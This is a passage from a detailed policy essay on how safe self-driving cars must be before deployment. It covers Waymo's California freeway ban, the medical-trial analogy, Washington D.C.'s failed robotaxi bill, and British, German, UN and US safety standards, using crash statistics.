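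The DMV has the stronger case, at least for a short ban. If Waymo's cars would otherwise drive 100 million freeway miles a year and prevent 80% of deaths, keeping them off the freeways would lead to about one additional death every two years. The ban would do more harm later if it slowed the spread of safer cars across the country, as in RAND's model. A few months of restriction on one type of road probably would not slow that spread, but several years might.

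### Data that could settle it

Waymo could argue for ending the ban by reporting its freeway mileage for each month and software version, along with every crash on those miles. Comparing its injury crashes with those of human drivers on the same freeways at the same hours would not require hundreds of millions of miles. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million freeway miles. Over 10 million miles they would have about 10, while Waymo's cars would have about two if they were as much safer than human drivers as they are on city streets. A car no better than a human driver would have two or fewer only 0.3% of the time.

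Even if the injury rate is low, the DMV needs to know how many construction zone closures the cars encountered, how many they entered, how fast they were going and how close they came to workers. Without the number of closures encountered, the agency can't tell whether three entries mean three failures in 50 or three in 50,000. It may already have some of this information, since Sierra Daily News reports that California's updated rules broaden the data companies must supply. Publishing it would let outsiders check the DMV's decision.

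Human drivers who enter work zones by mistake need to be counted too. Highway agencies could do this with cameras at a sample of zones, and phone or vehicle data might help. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) tests hard braking as an early indicator of crash risk. It describes a California freeway stretch with more than 80 crashes in ten years, where drivers braked hard over 70 times as often as on the average freeway in the state. Braking near work zones could also show danger before anyone is hit, although a car might not brake at all if the zone goes unnoticed.

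The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. A numerical target would make effectiveness easier to judge. Waymo's cars would need to pass about 3,000 closures without entering any to show with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. Its specialists can collect much of that evidence during the ban, because they can take the wheel before a car reaches the workers.

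## Washington, D.C., and the argument from medical trials

California barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep carrying passengers on city streets. Washington, D.C., does not allow driverless taxis at all. Waymo has been testing there since 2024 with a specialist behind the wheel, and a bill that would have opened the way to driverless service failed in November 2026. Some doctors argue that a city that bars driverless taxis is like a hospital that keeps patients on a placebo after a trial has shown the drug works.

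### The doctors' case

Slotkin made this argument in The New York Times in December 2025. Researchers sometimes end a trial early because the treatment is doing unexpected harm. They also do so when it works so well that "it would be unethical to continue giving anyone a placebo", as Slotkin put it in a passage quoted in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier. Slotkin thought Waymo's data on about 100 million driverless miles had reached that point. He told NHPR, in *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'*, that the data showed over 90% fewer of the worst crashes he sees, such as cars hitting pedestrians or striking each other side-on at intersections.

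In May 2026 Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol published an open letter with 18 other clinicians, including a former US Surgeon General. The letter, Doximity's *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America’s Road Deaths*, cites newer Waymo data covering 170 million miles, with 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The signatories asked Congress and NHTSA to make every operator report its crashes, its mileage and where its cars drive. Independent auditors would check the reports against police, insurance and medical records. The signatories also asked states and cities to replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" with rules that encourage deployment where the data support it, and named Washington, D.C., as one of the places with such barriers. They wanted governments to start planning for drivers who lose their jobs.

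### How a trial stops early

In a typical drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo. With enough patients, the two groups start out similar in age, health and other traits, including ones nobody measured. Any later difference in deaths is then due to the drug or luck.

Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of mistaking luck for a real effect. If a drug does nothing, one test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding an effect. Five such tests, spread evenly through the trial, have about a 14% chance of finding one at least once. Researchers therefore set a limit for each check before the trial starts, and make the early limits very strict. Under the common O'Brien-Fleming rule, a trial with five checks stops at the first only if luck would produce such a large difference in no more than about 1 in 200,000 trials. At the last check,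 the limit is about 1 in 24.

An independent board of doctors and statisticians checks the results during the trial. The company normally does not see the comparison until the trial ends, so it cannot stop when the results happen to look good. The American propranolol trial reported in 1981 worked this way. At a late check, the difference in deaths was 2.82 standard errors, above the stopping boundary of 2.23, and the trial ended about nine months early.

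Many boards will stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than they require to stop it for benefit. Medicine therefore also weights the two errors unequally, so its stopping rules are not an argument for *w* = 1.

### What the robotaxi data lack

Nobody set a boundary for Waymo in advance, but this hardly matters for serious injuries. If its cars were no better than human drivers, 58 crashes with a serious injury or death would be expected, and the chance of three or fewer would be far below one in a billion.

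The missing boundary matters a great deal when only deaths are counted. Human drivers would kill roughly four people in 271 million miles on city streets, so even a record with no deaths would have about a 2% chance of arising by luck, which would not satisfy a strict early boundary. Slotkin acknowledged in the interview that two people had already died in crashes involving Waymos, though he said neither was the Waymo's fault. Hospitalogy (2026), a healthcare newsletter that supports the letter, likens Waymo's record to a drug trial with a huge "mortality reduction", but the record so far shows a reduction in injuries.

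The lack of randomised groups is a more general weakness. Observational studies in the 1990s found far less heart disease among women who took hormones after the menopause than among women who did not. A large randomised trial then found slightly more heart disease in the hormone group. In 2002 its board stopped the trial early because the treatment was doing more harm than good. Women who chose hormones had tended to be healthier to begin with.

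Waymo likewise chooses where its cars drive, and its researchers have to adjust for the differences. But bias could explain the whole result only if human drivers on comparable trips had less than a fifth as many injury crashes as Waymo's benchmark assumes. The insurance institute's independent study also found a large reduction. The data are therefore good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers where they already operate, but weaker evidence about how they would handle Washington's snow, traffic circles and motorcades.

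Uber dispatches Waymos in Atlanta, according to Ride AI's *Doctors for AVs*, so it could run a real trial there. It could ask riders whether they would accept either a Waymo or a human driver, then randomly assign one to those who say yes. If the human drivers had 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, as in Waymo's benchmark, 5 million miles in each group would produce about 19 injury crashes with human drivers and three with Waymos. An independent board could set the boundaries and monitor the results. The trial would also compare Waymos with the ride-hailing drivers they replace, who may be safer or more dangerous than the average driver.

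Daniel Kraft, who signed the letter, told Hospitalogy that no American body can "stop the trial" as the FDA can for drugs. He wants Congress to create one that could halt unsafe tests and end the "human-driver placebo arm" once the benefit is overwhelming. Slotkin prefers a joint working group of NHTSA and the CDC, backed by law. Kraft's proposal would give a regulator an explicit duty to avoid wrongful withholding, which hardly any regulator has now. But ending a trial does not oblige anyone to take the drug, and a board that studied only crashes could not tell a city how to handle jobs or traffic. The closest medical comparison for Washington may be the drug lag between America and Britain.

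### One company's data

Schneier wrote that Slotkin's essay "honestly sounds like it was paid for by Waymo". Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* notes that Waymo employees wrote the main study the letter cites, and that Slotkin co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in healthcare. Slotkin replied that nobody pays him or Topol for their advocacy and that neither has a financial interest in any driverless car company. His reply addresses the suspicion about motives, but not the fact that the data come from Waymo.

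The signatories accept that relying on one operator's record is a problem, and their main federal request is meant to fix it. Waymo's record is not evidence of how safe a car from Tesla or Zoox is, but a law that allows "autonomous vehicles" in general would allow those cars too. A city could avoid this problem by requiring each company to show its own results.

Some objections to the data are weaker. *Don't let the robot drive yet*, a letter to a newspaper, calls it preposterous to compare 33 million Waymo miles with the 3 trillion that Americans drive in a year. But whether 33 million miles are enough depends on how many crashes they should contain, not on their share of all miles driven, just as a poll of 1,000 people can be accurate in a country of any size. At Waymo's benchmark rate, they would contain about 124 injury crashes. Reimer's point that Waymo's software keeps changing is a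 better objection, since a drug company cannot alter the pill halfway through a trial. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers* links to a report that Waymo is making its cars drive more like people.

Schneier also quotes a writer with a forthcoming book on driverless cars who draws the opposite lesson from medicine. The writer argues that if so many people had died in a drug trial, the trial would have stopped, and the company could not have defended itself by saying that cancer patients die anyway. But boards do take this into account in cancer trials, where they expect deaths in both groups and ask whether the drug group has more. The writer is right that a company has to report and investigate each unexpected death, whatever the average shows. Pedestrians, unlike cancer patients in a trial, also have not agreed to take part.

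### A bill with a small cap

Washington's delay began well before the 2026 bill. A 2020 law required the city's transport department, DDOT, to study how to deploy driverless cars safely, and DDOT missed its 2022 deadline. In December 2025 Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transport committee, was still refusing to advance a bill until the study was published, according to Axios' *Why D.C. hasn't greenlit Waymo and other robotaxis* (2025). He introduced his own bill the following spring and held a ten-hour hearing on it in July.

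*DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes the revised version that Allen released on November 10. Each operator could run at most 200 cars, with a limit of 800 for the whole city, and raising either limit would take a new law. DDOT could stop an operator immediately if its cars posed an imminent threat. If DDOT missed its deadline for deciding on an application, the applicant would get approval automatically. This rule would make DDOT's delays visible, as the FDA's deadlines did for that agency, but it could encourage the same rush to decide just before the deadline.

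The bill would also give ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain collectively and use part of the fees to retrain those who lost work. There would be little money for retraining, though. At 7.5 cents a mile and $750 a car, one full fleet would pay about $970,000 in its first year, and at most a quarter of that would go to retraining. If the fleet displaced 300 drivers, that would be at most about $800 each.

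On November 12 the committee deadlocked, which killed the bill (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

### Why members voted no

The members who voted no cited jobs, coordination with emergency services and the coming change of mayor. *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) also treats workers as the main issue in the dispute. Janeese Lewis George, the council member widely expected to be the next mayor, did the same in an October statement reprinted in *JLG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026). She began with the city's "jobs crisis", called it irresponsible to rush legalisation when AI threatened so many workers, and only then mentioned safety.

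Weighting machine errors heavily would not by itself have led to a no vote. If a 200-car fleet matched Waymo's record elsewhere, it would have about seven injury crashes a year, while human drivers would have about 41 over the same miles. A member who counted each of the fleet's crashes five times would get a total of 37, and should still have voted yes.

No safety threshold could satisfy someone whose main worry is jobs, because a car that never crashed would still displace drivers, probably more of them than a less safe car would. Velazquez (2026) reports opposition from unions whose members include cleaners, security guards and airport workers who drive for extra income.

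That worry is reasonable even for someone who cares only about deaths. Suppose a fleet displaced 300 drivers, and losing the work raised each one's yearly risk of death by 1 in 3,000. That would cause one death every ten years, about as many as the cars would prevent. Both numbers are guesses, and retraining could lower the risk, but the signatories of the doctors' letter also treat job loss as a health problem. But refusing the cars only postpones the loss, so delay helps drivers mainly if the city uses the time to prepare.

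Coordination with emergency services is a factual question about *H*, the harm the cars could do. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) says NHTSA is trying to rein in robotaxis that keep getting in the way of first responders. A single fleet would prevent so few deaths that one patient dying about every nine years because a robotaxi blocked an ambulance would cancel the saving in lives, though not in injuries. The bill required operators to give first responders guidance and to keep running during a power cut. A member who found this inadequate could have asked for a trial with the fire department before any launch.

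The change of mayor is a reason to wait a few months, because the new mayor's departments would have to run the programme, but it doesn't affect how safe the cars must be.

Unequal weighting probably still played a part. City Journal reports that Lewis George had earlier considered Waymo's service not safe enough for the city, and complains that such doubts were not tied to any standard the company could meet. Someone who believes the cars are unsafe but won't say what safety record would change their mind may be giving machine errors a very high weight, or may have other reasons for opposing the cars. Asking them for a number would help show which explanation is right.

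Other objections had little to do with crashes. Testifying for the Sierra Club, James (2026) asked for protections for public transport and privacy in *DC Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Needs Stronger Protections for Transit, Traffic Congestion*. Waymo complained that a cap of 200 cars could stop it from serving the city properly, according to Axios' *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer* (2026).

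### New York and Boston

Motives are similarly mixed elsewhere in the Northeast. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York proposed in January 2026 to allow robotaxis outside New York City, then withdrew the plan the next month because the legislature would not support it. In Boston, city councillors proposed in 2025 to require a human safety operator in every autonomous car and to study the effects on the city first. Requiring an operator would protect drivers' jobs as well as the public, so a councillor could support it for either reason.

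Advocates in New York respond by citing traffic deaths. Streetsblog's *U.S. Should Scale Autonomous Vehicles Thoughtfully, Not Slam the Brakes* (2026) points out that about two New Yorkers die in crashes every three days. As in Washington, though, the number of deaths a ban causes depends on how much of New York's driving autonomous cars would have done without it.

### What a year's delay costs Washington

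If each of 200 cars drives 150 miles a day, the fleet covers

200 × 150 × 365 ≈ 11 million miles a year.

Rogers estimates that a third or more of a fleet may be charging, being cleaned or under repair at any time. The 150-mile figure already allows for this, because it is roughly the average for Waymo's whole fleet of about 3,800 cars in the first half of 2026.

At the 2024 national rate, human drivers would kill 0.13 people over 11 million miles. Waymo's figures imply that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes in 271 million miles, or 3.1 per million miles. At that rate, this fleet would avoid about 34 a year. The table assumes that the cars would reduce deaths by the same 82% as injury crashes, which nobody has shown yet.

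| Fleet | Miles a year | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths avoided | Injury crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator at the cap (200 cars) | 11 million | 0.13 | 0.11 | 34 |
| The citywide cap (800 cars) | 44 million | 0.52 | 0.43 | 136 |

A year without one fleet results in about 0.11 additional deaths and 34 additional injury crashes, most of them minor. If the human crash count is accurate without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, the estimate of 34 injury crashes falls to about 21. It also falls if some passengers would otherwise have taken the Metro, or if the cars drive many empty miles that no human driver would have driven.

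Advocates sometimes imply far greater harm from delay. The *DC Autonomous Vehicle Delay Dashboard* lists all 129 road deaths in the city between January 2023, when its count of the delay begins, and December 2025. Even if 800 cars that never crashed had been running since the first day, they would have prevented only about 1.5 of those deaths.

The vote may not have delayed service by a full year either. Rogers thinks paid service would have been unlikely before 2028 even if the bill had passed, because a city budget had to fund it first and companies then had to complete months of driverless testing. If the council passes a new bill in time for the same budget, service might start hardly any later.

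### How a small cost could grow

A delay would cause few additional deaths in the first year because the fleet is small. Washington has about 44 road deaths a year. If driverless cars eventually did 80% of the city's driving with 82% fewer deaths, they would save about 29 lives a year. A delay that pushed the whole rollout back by a year would eventually result in about 29 additional deaths, nearly all of them years later, when few people would remember the vote.

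By the same arithmetic, delaying adoption nationwide by a year would lose about 26,000 lives, or about 70 for a single day. If Washington's refusal slowed national adoption by one day, it would do more harm than keeping out one capped fleet for 600 years. The harm of a local refusal therefore depends almost entirely on whether it affects the pace of national adoption, and by how much.

The delay may have no net effect at first. Two hundred cars are about 5% of Waymo's fleet, and if the company can't build cars fast enough, it will send them to Miami or Phoenix and prevent crashes there instead. Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This*, though firmly against delay, concedes that mapping, equipment costs and a lack of charging depots also hold the cars back. A city that starts late may also catch up, since it can start with better cars and learn from other cities'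 mistakes. In that case, many of the 29 lives would not be lost.

Refusals would matter more if they spread. Bills have failed in at least seven states, including Maryland and Virginia, which border Washington. If enough large cities stay closed, investors may put less money into the technology, and the cars will get less practice in dense, snowy places. Slotkin suggested in his interview that early adoption could bring outsized benefits. In his example, driverless cars handle 30% of travel and cut deaths by 40%, but he introduced this as a made-up number. If the cars are 90% safer, a 40% cut would require the trips they replace to be about one and a half times as deadly as average, which is possible if they mostly replace drunk and late-night driving.

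To estimate how much harm a refusal causes, researchers would need to know whether Waymo has cars standing idle because it lacks permits or sends every car it can get to another city. They could also check whether councils become more likely to reject a bill after a neighbouring city does, and whether cities that opened late, such as Miami, expanded faster than Phoenix did. Companies hold most of the fleet data, and a city could require permit applicants to disclose it.

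## British and American law on how safe a self-driving vehicle must be

California's regulator took Waymo off the freeways without naming a crash rate the cars had to meet, and Washington's council never set one either. Britain has written a benchmark into an Act of Parliament. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally. In judging that, the minister must have particular regard to a published statement of safety principles, and the Act gives those principles two aims. Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the June 17 consultation on a draft of the statement, sets them out:

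- authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers;
- road safety in Great Britain will be better with authorised vehicles on the roads than it would be without them.

### Why the two aims differ

The average driver's crash rate includes the crashes of people who are drunk, texting or half asleep, and a careful and competent driver is none of these. If Goodall's American estimate that such a driver has 33% fewer crashes than average holds in Britain, a vehicle must be about one and a half times as safe as the average driver to meet the first aim. A regulator who counted each death caused by the machine one and a half times (*w* = 1.5) would set the same requirement, which is well below the factor of four or five implied by the Chinese and Korean surveys. The gap between careful and average drivers is probably larger for deaths, because drunk drivers cause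 a larger share of deaths than of crashes.

The second aim compares road safety in the country with and without the vehicles, so it includes people who would have died in ordinary crashes, even though nobody can identify them. About 1,600 people a year die on Britain's roads. If self-driving cars were 20% safer than the average driver and did a tenth of the driving, they would save about 32 lives a year. They would achieve the second aim but fail the first, and the Act requires the principles to pursue both.

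The unseen harm of delay can still influence how strict the principles are. If no company could meet them, the roads would stay as dangerous as they are now, and the second aim would fail. A minister choosing between two versions of the principles therefore has a legal reason to prefer the one that gets safe vehicles onto the road sooner. But the Act does not require the minister to authorise any vehicle, or anyone to count the people who die while an application is pending.

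A vehicle can also pass the first test and fail the second. A robotaxi that crashes 33% less per mile than the average driver but drives one empty mile for every two with a passenger has as many crashes per passenger trip as the average driver. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a bus, the robotaxi trip makes the roads more dangerous.

### The standards the government turned down

In 2022 the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, which advise on law reform, considered three standards. A vehicle would have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded to the commissions' consultation wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else, and the commissions left the choice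 to ministers. The government at the time proposed the competent and careful driver standard. Of those who responded to that proposal, 56% were in favour and 39% against.

The standard of never causing a crash is the strictest of the three, and no vehicle could meet it over enough miles. The average-driver standard is the easiest to meet and to measure, since the crash statistics already exist. The careful and competent driver standard is harder to measure because nobody collects statistics on such drivers as a group.

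The Act allows the minister to require more than careful and competent driving, and some people who answered an earlier call for evidence wanted that. The Department for Transport declined because nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and because most of the behaviour people described as "higher" was what others called careful and competent. A stricter rule would also go beyond the new UN regulation, so developers would have to meet extra requirements for Britain alone. The department expected this to delay the vehicles and their safety benefits.

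The last reason is notable because regulators rarely count the harm of withholding a technology when they set a threshold. It would be more convincing with an estimate of how long the delay would be. The department also has evidence for a higher standard. A report by the consultancy DG Cities found that a standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support. If more people then used the vehicles, some delay might be worth it, as in the example of extra testing that reassures the public.

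The standard looks modest compared with the government's road safety target, which is to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured by 65% from 2022–24 levels by 2035. If serious injuries fell in proportion to Goodall's 33%, vehicles that only just met the standard would achieve about half of that cut, even if they did all the driving. Ministers must be hoping that the vehicles will be far safer than the law requires, and Waymo's record suggests that some will be.

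### The ten principles

Under the draft, a self-driving vehicle should

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions such as roadworks;
2. stay under control at all times, even when something unexpected happens;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave in ways other people can predict;
6. improve road safety for all;
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
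8. interact safely with emergency services;
9. drive itself only within the limits it was designed for;
10. suit the territory where it operates.

Several of these principles cover mistakes that have little effect on crash rates. A Waymo that enters a coned-off lane breaks the first principle whether or not it hits anyone, and one that blocks an ambulance breaks the eighth.

The sixth draft principle resembles Koopman and Widen's constraint against shifting danger onto particular groups, but it is loosely worded. In the consultation, the department says that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group. Under the draft principle, however, vehicles need only avoid a "disproportionate increase" in a group's risk. If a fleet halved total deaths, doubling pedestrian deaths would surely break the principle, but it is unclear whether raising them by 5% would. A developer needs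 to know this before designing the car.

Under the tenth principle, a developer that compares its vehicle with human drivers must use similar places and British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Using British drivers could matter because they kill about 0.48 people per 100 million miles, compared with 1.19 in the United States. A car that killed half as many people per mile as the average American driver would have a rate of 0.60, which is worse than the average British driver's. The car would probably do better on British roads, since part of the difference comes from the roads, but its percentage improvement over American drivers may not carry over to Britain.

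The department left out eight other candidate principles. It regards one, the ability to drive without human monitoring, as implicit, and wants to deal with the other seven elsewhere: cyber security, explainability, seatbelts and other risks to passengers, passengers' wellbeing, software updates, cooperation with investigators, and sharing what companies learn from incidents. The principles also do not cover the moment when a car hands control back to a person. This division is sensible if the other rules turn out to be good, but the department has yet to consult on the details of authorisation. The omission of software updates deserves the most attention, because one update can change how a whole fleet drives overnight.

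### Judging behaviour instead of crash rates

The principles describe how a vehicle should drive but set no target for crashes. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests and the agency that approves new vehicles have adapted the driving examiner's framework to assess self-driving vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar assessment for automated lane keeping, which would use a driver good enough to enter examiner training as the benchmark.

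The Department for Transport assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. A driving test works for people partly because anyone who can handle a roundabout also knows not to drive off with a person under the car. The same inference can fail for a self-driving car, as when one of Cruise's cars pulled over after a collision, which is normally the right behaviour, and dragged a woman trapped under it 20 feet.

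Suggestions for a numerical standard included having a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or matching the safest few per cent of them. The department objects that early fleets will be too small to prove anything, that police crash records are incomplete and unreliable in some regions, and that results will arrive too late to help with the first authorisation. techUK, an industry body, argues that comparisons with ordinary crash statistics will be largely ineffective until self-driving vehicles are as widespread as human-driven ones.

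The department is right about deaths. By the arithmetic in "Driving to Safety", a fleet would need to drive about 625 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than the average British driver, and over 900 million to show that it was no worse than the careful driver. A thousand robotaxis, each driving 150 miles a day, would take about 17 years to cover the longer distance.

Injury data are much more informative and accumulate much faster. British drivers have very roughly 0.3 reported injury collisions per million miles. In a year, those thousand robotaxis would drive 55 million miles. Over that distance, average drivers would have about 16 injury collisions, careful drivers about 11, and cars with Waymo's 82% advantage about three. A fleet only as safe as careful drivers would have three or fewer about 0.5% of the time. City streets have more collisions than the national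 average, so the difference would show even sooner. techUK's argument is therefore too pessimistic, and a numerical target could work for monitoring even if it cannot work for the first approval.

The department itself uses such numbers when they support its case. It cites Waymo's 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles as evidence that current vehicles outperform average drivers, but notes that other companies' vehicles may not. It also cites a finding that human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in 2020. Self-driving vehicles would not necessarily prevent that share of collisions, because they make errors of their own.

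Once authorised vehicles are in use, the transport secretary must publish an annual report on how well they perform, including whether they are meeting the Act's two aims. Officials will have powers to demand data and impose penalties, and independent inspectors will investigate incidents. The department has not chosen how it will measure performance. According to its summary of the call for evidence, also published as *Automated vehicles* (2026), many respondents wanted more than crash counts, and some wanted companies to be required to report near misses. The annual report will show the effects of approving vehicles, but not the effects of refusing them or deciding slowly, unless the department adds how many applications are waiting and for how long.

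### What 84 people thought of "careful and competent"

The government also commissioned research on whether the public would accept the standard. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops, one for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of three places: Leicester, a large city; Stirling, a small city; and the area around Acle, a village in rural Norfolk. The 45 drivers and 39 non-drivers who took part were not a representative sample, and the researchers did not treat them as one.

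Participants first discussed their own experience of the roads, then watched a video about self-driving vehicles and questioned an expert. The researchers then introduced the benchmark, gave them figures for deaths and serious injuries, and showed them a graph ranging from dangerous driving, through the average driver, to careful and competent driving. After that, participants sorted driving scenarios, imagined a trip to hospital and ranked different kinds of safety evidence.

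The researchers surveyed them online in the week before the workshop and again in the week after.

| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for self-driving vehicles? | Before (87 people) | After (84 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Most of the change came from people who had been unsure. The number saying no fell only from 15 to 9. The share who agreed that the same standard could apply to human drivers and machines also rose, from 55% to 89%.

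Participants broadly agreed that matching the average driver was not enough, but they disagreed widely about what would be. Some wanted vehicles to beat the top 5% of drivers, while others suggested matching a driving instructor or meeting the standard of an advanced driving test. One driver in Leicester wanted "exceptionally careful and competent", and one rural non-driver would accept very little short of perfection, but someone in Stirling thought half of all drivers were already careful and competent. A non-driver in Leicester wanted to give machines the leniency people get, since we do not ban everyone from driving after one crash. When participants discussed particular collisions, they rarely accepted an excuse and usually thought a careful and competent driver would have avoided the collision.

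The casualty figures changed fewer minds than the explanation of the standard. People who already thought well of British drivers found the figures proportionate to the amount of driving, and people who did not found them high. A few rural non-drivers decided that most drivers were not careful after all, including one who realised how often crashes on the local main road were in the news.

DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a separate survey in which 92% of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, less than half the official number. People can see a crash that happens near them but not the national total, and someone who thinks the roads are twice as safe as they are will also underestimate the harm of delaying self-driving vehicles.

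The rise in support is hard to interpret because the graph put careful and competent driving at the top of the scale. Participants liked the standard more once they understood it as well above average, and the researchers recommend describing it as the standard of "only" the very best drivers. But the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes it as the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely. Every driver is supposed to meet it, and those who don't can be prosecuted for careless driving. The two descriptions can be reconciled, because most people can drive carefully and competently but hardly anyone does so on every trip, tired or not, for decades. A machine that never lapsed would be much better than the average driver, but still not four times as safe. A government that lets people expect vehicles to match the top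 5% of drivers may lose their trust when they find out what the law requires.

The session plan also had no exercise in which people weighed a stricter standard against a longer wait. The workshops therefore show that informed people want more than average safety, but not how many extra deaths in ordinary crashes they would accept to get it.

Participants were much clearer about who should check the vehicles' safety. Asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety results, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. None thought companies should set the standards or assess their own compliance. Many would want less proof once the vehicles were familiar. These answers fit the student surveys, in which distrust explained much of the extra safety people demanded.

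### Since the consultation closed

The consultation ended on September 9, and ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) came out a day later. ITS UK, which represents the transport technology industry, supports the draft but wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. So the industry does not all agree that the numbers should be left out. As of early December, the government does not appear to have published a response or a final statement.

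A robotaxi company will need local consent as well as national authorisation, because the Act requires it for services that resemble taxis. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discussed the criteria for giving that consent in the capital. They include congestion, accessibility and the mayor's transport strategy as well as road danger, and a separate chapter covers taxi drivers' jobs. London could therefore refuse a car that meets the national safety standard, for reasons much like those of Washington's council.

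### Germany's commission and the UN regulation

Positive risk balance comes from an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry and chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. The second of the 20 rules in its 2017 report permits the licensing of automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving, "a positive balance of risks". The third rule adds that if the balance is positive, some unavoidable remaining risk is not a reason to bar them.

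The sixth rule goes further than anything in the British Act, because under it introducing automated systems may be ethically required if they can reduce harm that people now cause. Wrongly withholding them is then a moral error as well as a missed opportunity, though the rule gives nobody a right to an approval. The commission also put the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations, and it said that the people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it.

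The commission compared machines with human driving in general, so the car that is 20% safer would pass, even though it fails Britain's first aim. The commission asked only that a system "promise" an improvement and did not say how sure a regulator must be, so a regulator could not tell from the rule whether to approve a car with a 60% chance of being safer than people.

The UN regulation on automated driving systems uses nearly the same benchmark as Britain. As the Department for Transport quotes it, the regulation requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk, and for this it needs a safety management system, credible test methods, a structured safety case, and a way to monitor and report on vehicles in service. The department published its draft a week before the UN forum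 adopted the regulation, which it expected to come into force in early 2027.

The phrase "unreasonable risk" is vague on its own. An earlier UN regulation, on automated lane keeping, defined it by comparison with human drivers, as more risk than a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle would pose. Some respondents to Britain's call for evidence still found the phrase too vague to apply, and thought it might clash with the Act's phrase "acceptably safe". Under the UN system, a government authority must approve a vehicle before it is sold, so at least an official decides what "unreasonable risk" means in each case.

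### The American bills

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on February 5, would extend this approach to self-driving systems. Before selling one, a company would have to develop a safety case supporting its conclusion that the system will not pose an unreasonable risk of crashes, death or injury.

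The case would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions the system is designed for, the company's hazard analysis, and how the vehicle responds to a possible crash. It would also have to show that the system can, among other things, respond to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, obey traffic law, and stop safely when it reaches its limits. The bill contains no comparison with human drivers. It requires the company to state the acceptance criteria it used, so in effect each company would choose and explain its own deployment threshold.

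The company would give the safety case to NHTSA on request, but the bill does not require anyone in government to read it before the car goes on sale. In the British call for evidence, critics objected to relying on manufacturers' safety cases without enough independent scrutiny, and compared this unfavourably with how governments license drivers and regulate medicines. Under the plan they were criticising, officials assess each vehicle before authorising it, so their objection has more force against the American bill. A safety case can lack necessary reasoning, as Feakins and colleagues found in a template for AI models, and the company that wrote it is badly placed to notice.

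The best defence of self-certification is that it avoids the kind of long approval delays that kept useful drugs from American patients. NHTSA could still order recalls and fine companies that broke the rules. These powers work if the harm appears quickly and somebody has the data. The bill would improve on current law by requiring companies to report their mileage every quarter as well as their serious crashes, so outsiders could calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. But the mileage requirement would end after five years, when some companies might only just have driven enough miles for a useful crash rate.

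Once a company had developed a safety case, the bill would also prevent states from banning the sale of its vehicles or their introduction into interstate commerce. States would keep their powers over traffic law, registration, insurance and congestion, and lawyers would probably argue for years about whether those powers allow a ban like Washington's on driverless taxis.

The bill would stop states from requiring companies to report serious crashes to them directly. States would get the information from a federal database instead, and a company would have at least 30 days after a crash to report it there. California suspended Cruise 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and under the bill the state might not have had the report by then.

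Trucks and buses come under a different bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, which is a five-year, $580 billion transport package. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) explains that the bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a national standard. Manufacturers would have to show through a documented safety case that an automated truck or bus performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. A person would have to be on board when the vehicle carried hazardous materials or mainly children. A committee that included unions, industry, police, insurers and safety advocates would recommend further rules, such as how many trucks one remote worker may be responsible for.

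The trucking bill is clearer than the SELF DRIVE Act because it includes a comparison with human drivers. It doesn't say who would review the safety case or which human drivers to use in the comparison, and the department would presumably settle both when it wrote the standard. The choice of drivers matters a great deal to other road users, since about four in five people killed in crashes with large trucks are outside the truck.

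### The standards compared

| Standard | Benchmark | Proof required before release | Does the harm of withholding count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission, 2017 | Human driving in general | A "promise" of less harm; no level of confidence given | Yes, as a moral reason to introduce the system |
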